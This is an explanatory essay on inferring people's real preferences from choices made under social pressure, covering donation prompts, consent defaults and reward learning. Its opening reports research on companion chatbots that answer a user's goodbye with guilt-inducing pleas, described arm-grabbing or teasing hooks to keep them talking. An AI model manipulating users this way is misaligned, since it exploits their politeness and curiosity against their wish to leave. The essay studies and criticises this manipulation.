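| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A plea not to leave because the bot exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
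| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A hint that the bot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The paper describes the largest effect as up to 14 times as much engagement, though the average message counts give a ratio closer to 16. A system that learned only from extra time or messages would rank grabbing the user's arm second among the six replies and the ordinary goodbye last.

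De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative message. In 75.4% of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% they were polite about it. One participant reassured the bot that it had "been more than enough." Another, responding to a bot's plea that it existed only for them, said they were leaving and that it would stop existing. An engagement measure would count both messages as signs of interest.

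The six replies did not all work the same way. Everyone who wrote back to the hint about one more thing showed curiosity, which is closer to temptation than to pressure. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after the other manipulative replies, since some of them wrote back to object. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of any reply.

Guilt did not explain the extra messages either, which counts against a simple explanation based on social pressure. But the participants had known the bot for only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to a companion bot every day for a year may feel more guilt about leaving. Politeness can also make leaving awkward without causing guilt, and the researchers did not test whether politeness explained the extra messages.

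Another limitation of the experiment is that the researchers told participants to say goodbye. Some may have been happy to keep talking, but the people who got an ordinary goodbye left after 16 seconds on average, so most participants probably had no strong wish to stay.

Many users leave chatbot conversations without saying goodbye. Only 23.2% of real conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot included a farewell, and 11.5% of those with Flourish did. Leaving silently may just be convenient, but it also avoids any plea to stay. A developer who studied only the replies to such pleas would miss the people who disliked them enough to leave silently.

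In a final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A company that judged its farewells by how long people stayed afterwards would see the benefit immediately and the loss of users only later. When those users stopped opening the app, its records would not show whether they had lost interest in the companion or were tired of being asked to stay.

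## What data would tell pressure, temptation and dislike apart?

A company that knows only that people have stopped opening its app can't work out why by studying the same records more closely. It needs to see how people act when circumstances change, and to make an assumption about how their actions relate to what they value.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general limit on learning values from behaviour. They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce that behaviour.

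Priya, one of the four app users, donates when the app asks her and never uses the donate button on the settings page. All of these explanations fit:

| What Priya values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Giving is worth −2 and refusing a request is worth −4 | She picks the best option |
| Giving is worth +2 | She forgets or puts it off unless somebody asks |
| Nothing | She says yes to prompts and ignores buttons by habit |
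| Giving is worth +2 and refusing a request is worth +4 | She always picks the worst option |

A charity might favour the second explanation. Priya would pay $2 to avoid the prompt, which is evidence against it, but the charity could reply that avoiding the prompt is another lapse and that she would be glad to have given.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A full account of someone's values and planner is enough to work out their behaviour, so the behaviour alone can't take much longer to describe than the account. The third explanation is the behaviour plus an instruction to repeat it, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. The fourth is the first with the signs reversed, so it is about as simple as the first.

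The result depends on the programming language used to measure an explanation's length, and a contrived language could make the right explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that any explanation people would accept is complicated, partly because people disagree about what counts as rational.

In practice nobody believes that Priya always picks the worst option. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people rule this out using shared "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation. Watching someone in more situations helps only in combination with these assumptions.

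The tests below assume that people mostly do what is best for them, except when they act on urges they would rather not have, and that avoiding the discomfort of refusing is not part of the value of giving. Someone who thinks Priya is at her best when other people are watching could accept every result and still conclude that she ought to be asked.

### Four tests

The app can show its donation prompt or not, and it can keep the donate button or remove it. Suppose that:

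- the button tempts Tom as much as the prompt does
- leaving the button alone costs nothing, since nobody sees it
- everyone knows the button exists and foresees what they will do
- nobody gives twice
- nobody feels guilty about paying to avoid a prompt

| | Priya | Tom | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer when the app asks | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Uses the button when nobody asks | no | yes | yes | no |
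| Pays to stop the prompt, with the button still there | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Pays to remove the button, with no prompt | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first row repeats the answers from the original example. In the second row, Priya has no one to refuse, so she acts on her value of −2 and doesn't give. Tom's urge of 4 outweighs his value of −2, so he gives. Nina gives because giving is worth +1 to her, and Omar doesn't because it is worth −1 to him.

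Priya, Omar, Tom and Nina each get −2 when the prompt appears, whether or not the button exists. If the prompt is removed and the button stays, Priya and Omar get 0, Tom still gives and gets −2, and Nina gives without the interruption and gets +1. The differences between these results and −2 are the prices in the third row.

The last row compares having the button with having no way to give. Priya and Omar never use the button, so they would pay nothing to remove it. Removing it would take Tom from −2 to 0, so he would pay up to $2 for that. Nina would lose her +1, so she would pay up to $1 to keep it.

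The button also separates temptation from pressure in people who refuse, even though the two have identical formulas when a request is the only way to give. Suppose two people value giving at −5, but one has a refusal cost of 3 and the other loses 3 by resisting an urge to give. The pressured person would pay 3 to stop the prompt and nothing to remove the button. The tempted person would pay 3 to remove the button but nothing to stop the prompt, because they would still have to resist the button.

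Real choices are noisier. Under the logit rule with β = 1, Priya says yes to the prompt 88% of the time and Omar 27%. One yes is therefore about 3.3 times as likely from Priya as from Omar, and three yeses in a row are about 35 times as likely. These answers distinguish the two much better than the switch that turns prompts off, which both use equally often.

### People who pass for someone else

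The tests can give the wrong answer if the assumptions fail.

| | Answer when asked | Uses the button | Pays to stop the prompt | Pays to remove the button | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, if only prompts tempt him | yes | no | 2 | 0 | Priya |
| Nina, if she never finds the button | yes | no | 2 | 0 | Priya |
| Tom, if he doesn't foresee giving in | yes | yes | 0 | 0 | a contented donor |
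| Someone who values giving at −5 and has a refusal cost of 2 | no | no | 2 | 0 | Omar |

Two further tests would separate most of these people. One is a prompt people can refuse without anyone knowing. Priya would refuse it, but Tom and Nina would still say yes, even if Tom ignores the button and Nina can't find it. The other is a notice that interrupts people without asking for anything. Nina would pay 3 to avoid it and Omar 2, while Priya, Tom and the person in the last row would pay nothing.

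Neither test helps if Tom doesn't foresee giving in, because he then behaves just like someone who is happy to give. The app would have to ask him later whether he was glad he gave, which is one more request, and he may not answer honestly.

Guilt about opting out would blur the payments as well, since it lowers what people will pay to avoid a prompt.

### Randomising the request and hiding the refusal

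Few apps could sell users a way to avoid a request, but most can randomly assign users to different versions. Suppose an app does this with three groups. The first gets a prompt and knows that the charity will see the answer, the second gets a prompt that its members can refuse in secret, and the third gets only the button. The table shows a made-up population of 100.

| | People | Prompt, answer seen | Prompt, refusal hidden | Button only |
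|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would rather not give, find refusing hard | 20 | yes | no | no |
| Tempted by prompts and by the button | 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Tempted only by prompts | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| Glad to give, remember the button | 15 | yes | yes | yes |
| Glad to give, forget the button | 15 | yes | yes | no |
| Would rather not give, refuse easily | 30 | no | no | no |
| Share who give | | 70% | 50% | 25% |

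Hiding the refusal lowers giving by 20 percentage points, which is the share of people who gave because refusing was hard. The prompt with a hidden refusal raises giving by 25 points compared with the button. Some of these extra donors needed a reminder and others gave in to an urge, but the experiment can't show how many there are of each. It also can't show how many of the 25% who use the button were tempted and how many were glad to give. To find that out, the app would need to let people lock the button.

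Refusals are hard to hide. Dana and colleagues hid them by disguising any gift as an extra payment. An app could tell users that it will cancel a random share of the yeses, so that a missing donation wouldn't prove that someone refused, but this works only if people believe it. Hiding the answer also takes away the credit for giving, so if some people give to look generous, the 20 points will include them too.

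Randomly announcing a request doesn't show why people avoid it unless the experimenter also changes how burdensome the request is. The doorstep experiments with flyers showed how many people avoid a fundraiser they know is coming, and how many gifts depend on the visit being unexpected.

Research in neighbouring fields has reached similar conclusions. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) asks whether people choose alike because they share tastes or because they copy each other. Separating the two requires comparing the choices people make without social information with those they make under outside social influence. In *Demand Analysis under Latent Choice Constraints*, Agarwal and Somaini (2022) study kidney patients whose nearest dialysis centre may be turning people away without the researcher knowing. They prove that telling patients' preferences apart from centres' refusals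 requires one factor that affects only what patients prefer and another that affects only which centres will take them. By analogy, an app would need to vary how worthwhile the donation is, for example by offering to match it, and separately vary how hard it is to refuse.

A learner can predict people's choices well and still infer the wrong motive. Bhattacharya, Dupas and Kanaya (2019), in *Demand and Welfare Analysis in Discrete Choice Models with Social Interactions*, show that when people influence each other, choice data can be enough to predict demand but not to work out who is better off, because different mechanisms can have the same influence on choices but different effects on welfare. An app might predict exactly how many donations a prompt will raise without determining whether the prompt is reminding people or pressuring them.

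### When the answer depends on how the question is put

Sometimes every version of a request influences the answer. A consent switch has to start on or off, and some people will leave it wherever it starts. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, work out what an observer can learn in this situation. They use "frame" for any feature that affects what people choose but not which option they would prefer to end up with.

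In one example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out. The informative customers are those who go against the default, the 40% who opt in and the 35% who opt out. If the company assigned customers to the two defaults at random, about 75% of them would choose the same way under both, and 40/75, or 53%, of these consistent customers prefer to share. Across all customers, between 40% and 65% prefer to share.

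This calculation has the big practical advantage of needing only one choice from each person. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a more cautious rule that counts one option as better than another only if people never choose the second when the first is available. Applying this rule to an individual requires observing their choices under several frames, and it doesn't rank the options for anyone whose choice changes between frames.

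Goldin and Reck's method makes four assumptions. The frame must not change what people want, and which frame people see must be unrelated to who they are. People who choose the same way under both frames must be choosing what they prefer. The frame must push everyone it affects in the same direction. If some people opt out just because a company tried to opt them in, the last assumption fails, and the limits in the example widen to between 5% and 100%.

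The third assumption fails for Tom. If the visible and hidden prompts are the two frames for the population of 100 above, the method finds that 80 people answer the same way under both and that 50 of them say yes. It therefore estimates that 62.5% of these consistent people prefer to give. The true figure is 37.5%, because 20 of the 50 are tempted under both frames. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method, like ordinary inference from choices, misreads any bias that is present under every frame.

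Consistent people may also differ from everyone else. In the earlier example of chatbot users, 40% were willing to share their chats, but the company recorded 90% consent with the switch on by default and 15% with it off. The method counts 25% of users as consistent, and 60% of them are willing to share, compared with only a third of the other 75%.

In *Which Way To Nudge*, Goldin (2015) argues that when a company or government chooses a default, inconsistent people matter most because their choice depends on it. Goldin and Reck suggest estimating inconsistent people's preferences from those of consistent people with similar characteristics, or by changing how strongly the frame affects people, perhaps by having some of them memorise a ten-digit number first. In data on an employer's pension plan, they found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were more likely to prefer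 enrolling.

Pressure may be easier to identify. If people say yes when someone is watching but refuse when nobody can see, the private refusal shows what they do without pressure. An observer who trusts that choice doesn't need to guess their preferences from other people's.

### Motives that appear in mixed choices

A person who is embarrassed about avoiding a request may avoid it only when they have another excuse. *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2016) shows how to detect this from choices alone. In its example, a recruiter picks the woman when a man and a woman have the same qualification, but picks the man when one has an MBA and the other a PhD. No fixed ranking of the four possible candidates can produce these choices. The choices reveal an explicit preference for women and an implicit preference for men, meaning one that has more influence when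 other differences obscure it.

The same pattern could appear at a supermarket with a bell-ringer outside. Suppose a shopper has to choose between two doors on the bakery side, one with a bell-ringer and one without, and takes the door with the bell-ringer. He does the same with two doors on the pharmacy side. But when the doors are on different sides, he always takes the quiet one, since he might simply need bread. Arranged in order, his choices form a loop:

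bell-ringer at the bakery > quiet bakery door > bell-ringer at the pharmacy > quiet pharmacy door > bell-ringer at the bakery.

Cunningham and de Quidt call this loop a figure 8. It shows the shopper's implicit preference for avoiding the bell-ringer, which an observer who compared only doors on the same side would miss. If he simply disliked the charity or noise, he would choose the quiet door every time.

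The method assumes that a choice reveals less about one feature when the options also differ in other ways. A loop of three choices is weaker evidence than the full figure 8 because it may not show which feature the hidden motive concerns. Even the figure 8 shows the direction of the motive but not its strength.

It also doesn't prove that the shopper is worried about what the bell-ringer thinks. He may be following a rule, such as never walking away from a charity without a reason, or he may not know that the bell-ringer influences him. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017), a blog post by Cunningham, compares this lack of awareness to being led by a guide dog with a bias towards men. The owner would notice the bias if two candidates differed only in sex, but not if the man also had a PhD, which could explain the dog's pull. Cunningham and de Quidt suggest looking at how earlier choices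 affect later ones. Someone protecting an image has to stay consistent with what observers have already seen, whereas someone unaware of the motive doesn't.

Comparing people can also help. Ribeiro (2026), in *Choice and welfare under social constraints*, studies groups whose members face a social constraint that the observer only partly knows. Their preferences are easier to recover when their choices differ and when the observer knows more about the constraint. Suppose all ten people in an office give $10 towards a colleague's leaving present. They may all be fond of him, or nobody may feel able to give less. If three give nothing, and the observer knows that everybody faces the same expectation, the other seven gifts are better evidence of fondness, because it was possible to refuse. The students who handed over their phones are like the office where everyone gave.

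*Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (2019) found that laypeople treat norms as constraints shared by a group and preferences as particular to individuals, and that a model without either one could not make accurate inferences. A learner could make the same assumption. If most users give in to the same asker but ignore the button, the asker is a more likely explanation than that they all happen to have the same tastes. The assumption would be less useful for people who find refusing much harder than others do.

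### Designing requests that are easier to interpret

Making it easier to say no reduces the discomfort of refusing, but a small reduction may change nothing. Priya's discomfort at refusing is 4, and she values giving at −2. If friendlier wording lowers the discomfort to 3, she still gives and still loses 2. If it lowers the discomfort to 1, she refuses and loses only 1. A company that tested the friendlier wording and saw no change in her answers might wrongly conclude that she had never felt any pressure. This may be why telling people they could refuse made no clear difference in the phone experiment, though the notice may also have had no effect on their discomfort.

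A "don't ask again" setting spares people repeated refusals. The system should record it as a choice about the prompts, not as a refusal of the thing requested. People who turn off the prompts and then use the button are probably like Nina. If they give nothing later, that is weaker evidence, since they may not know about the button. Offering the setting in advance, as well as inside the prompt, also helps people who would feel awkward choosing it in front of the asker.

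Having someone other than the system being rated ask the questions should reduce politeness, if people are polite to software at all. In the earlier example of 100 users, a separate asker would remove the polite answers but not the non-response bias. It could make that bias worse, because people may be less likely to open a survey from a company they don't know. Paying a small random sample to answer would probably be better than repeatedly asking everyone.

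The simplest change is to record whether each answer followed a prompt. Suppose the refusal cost is 4, β = 1, and a learner is inferring whether a user values giving at +2 or −2. An unprompted gift is about 7.4 times as likely from a user at +2 as from one at −2, but a yes to a prompt is only about 1.13 times as likely. A no to a prompt is about 48 times as likely from the user at −2. The learner can't use these differences if the database stores only "yes" and "no". It would also help to store whether the user could skip the question, which option was easiest to click, and how many times the system had already asked.

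### Learners that model the decision to respond

These records are useful only if the learner can take account of them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives a general method for robots that learn from people. The designer lists the options the person had, including ones nobody mentioned, and specifies what each would mean for the robot's behaviour. The learner then applies the Boltzmann rule. When someone switches a robot off, the unstated alternative was to let it continue, so the robot can infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do.

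Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that finds a pristine carpet beside a paved path, infers that people have avoided walking on the carpet, and concludes that it should avoid it too. This reasoning is sensible for carpets, but if people avoided a corridor because a fundraiser usually stood there, a robot that reasoned the same way might infer that they wanted the corridor kept clean.

Their formula scores each option by how good the robot's resulting behaviour is. The discomfort of saying no is not part of the robot's behaviour, so a designer would have to add it. Suppose a prompt offers yes and no, and the user can also ignore it. Yes is worth g, no is worth −4, and ignoring the prompt is worth −1. With β = 1, the rule predicts:

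| | Yes | No | Ignores the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant user (g = −2) | 26% | 4% | 71% |
| Willing user (g = +1) | 88% | 1% | 12% |

If a learner discards ignored prompts, it is left with only the reluctant user's answers, 88% of which are yes. Including the ignored prompts gives it evidence of reluctance, because the reluctant user is about six times as likely to ignore a prompt as the willing one. But effort can also make people ignore prompts. If answering takes a willing user effort worth 3, she will ignore the prompt 73% of the time. To tell effort from reluctance, the learner still needs data from different conditions, such as a prompt that takes one tap to answer.

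Treating non-response as a choice needs no new mathematics, but designers have to include it among the options. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models six kinds of feedback as choices among options. The options for a rating are the scores on a scale, and those for a comparison are the two behaviours being compared, so neither set includes declining to answer.

Jeon and colleagues also propose learning from a person's choice of how to give feedback, which they call meta-choice. Someone who turns a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or tell it what to do, and that choice is evidence too. Similarly, a learner could treat turning off prompts as a choice not to say no to them. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may be wrong about the options people were considering, and that adapting to a mistaken model of people can do more harm than good.

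The same framework can help a robot decide when to ask. The robot can pick the type of feedback it expects to learn most from, and Jeon and colleagues note that designers could subtract costs such as the person's time. Pressure changes this calculation. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that its user wants to accept a meeting. A wrong decision in either direction costs her 5, so accepting without asking has an expected cost of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, while interrupting her to ask costs 1.

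| Refusal cost | What she does if she doesn't want the meeting | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | says no | 1 |
| 2 | says no | 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.6 |
| 6 | says yes | 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.5 |

The assistant should ask only in the first case. In the second, her answer is accurate, but the discomfort of giving it makes asking slightly worse than guessing. In the third, she accepts whether or not she wants the meeting, so the assistant interrupts her and learns nothing. An assistant that counted only her time would ask in all three cases.

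### The cost of asking less

Guessing more often also means making more mistakes that nobody corrects. Suppose an app has 1,000 users and has misread the tastes of 100 of them. A prompt asks users whether the app has their tastes right. Each prompt causes every user annoyance worth 10 cents and leads 30% of the users who are still misread to correct the mistake. Nobody corrects it without a prompt. The table gives the total cost over four weeks.

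| | One prompt a week | One prompt at the start | No prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mistake costs a user $1 a week | $577 | $380 | $400 |
| A mistake costs a user $5 a week | $1,287 | $1,500 | $2,000 |

How often the app should ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Asking once is best when the harm is small, as it usually is for a film recommendation, but asking weekly is best when it is serious, as with permission to delete someone's files. The calculation assumes that users answer honestly. If some misread users say the app is right just to close the prompt, each request also strengthens the app's mistaken estimate.

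A company that only wants to know about its users in general has little reason to ask millions of them every month. A random sample of 1,000 people who all answer gives a percentage to within about 3 points, however many users there are. Sampling doesn't work for correcting mistakes about individuals, because the app can't fix one person's settings with someone else's answer.

A company that cuts back on prompts may also fail to notice that it is losing corrections, because the prompts were how it found out about mistakes. It could keep prompting a small random group at the old rate and compare how often that group and other users correct the app. A visible control for correcting the app at any time would recover some of the lost corrections without pressing anyone for an answer. It would work best for people who notice that something is wrong, while others might have noticed only because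 the app asked.
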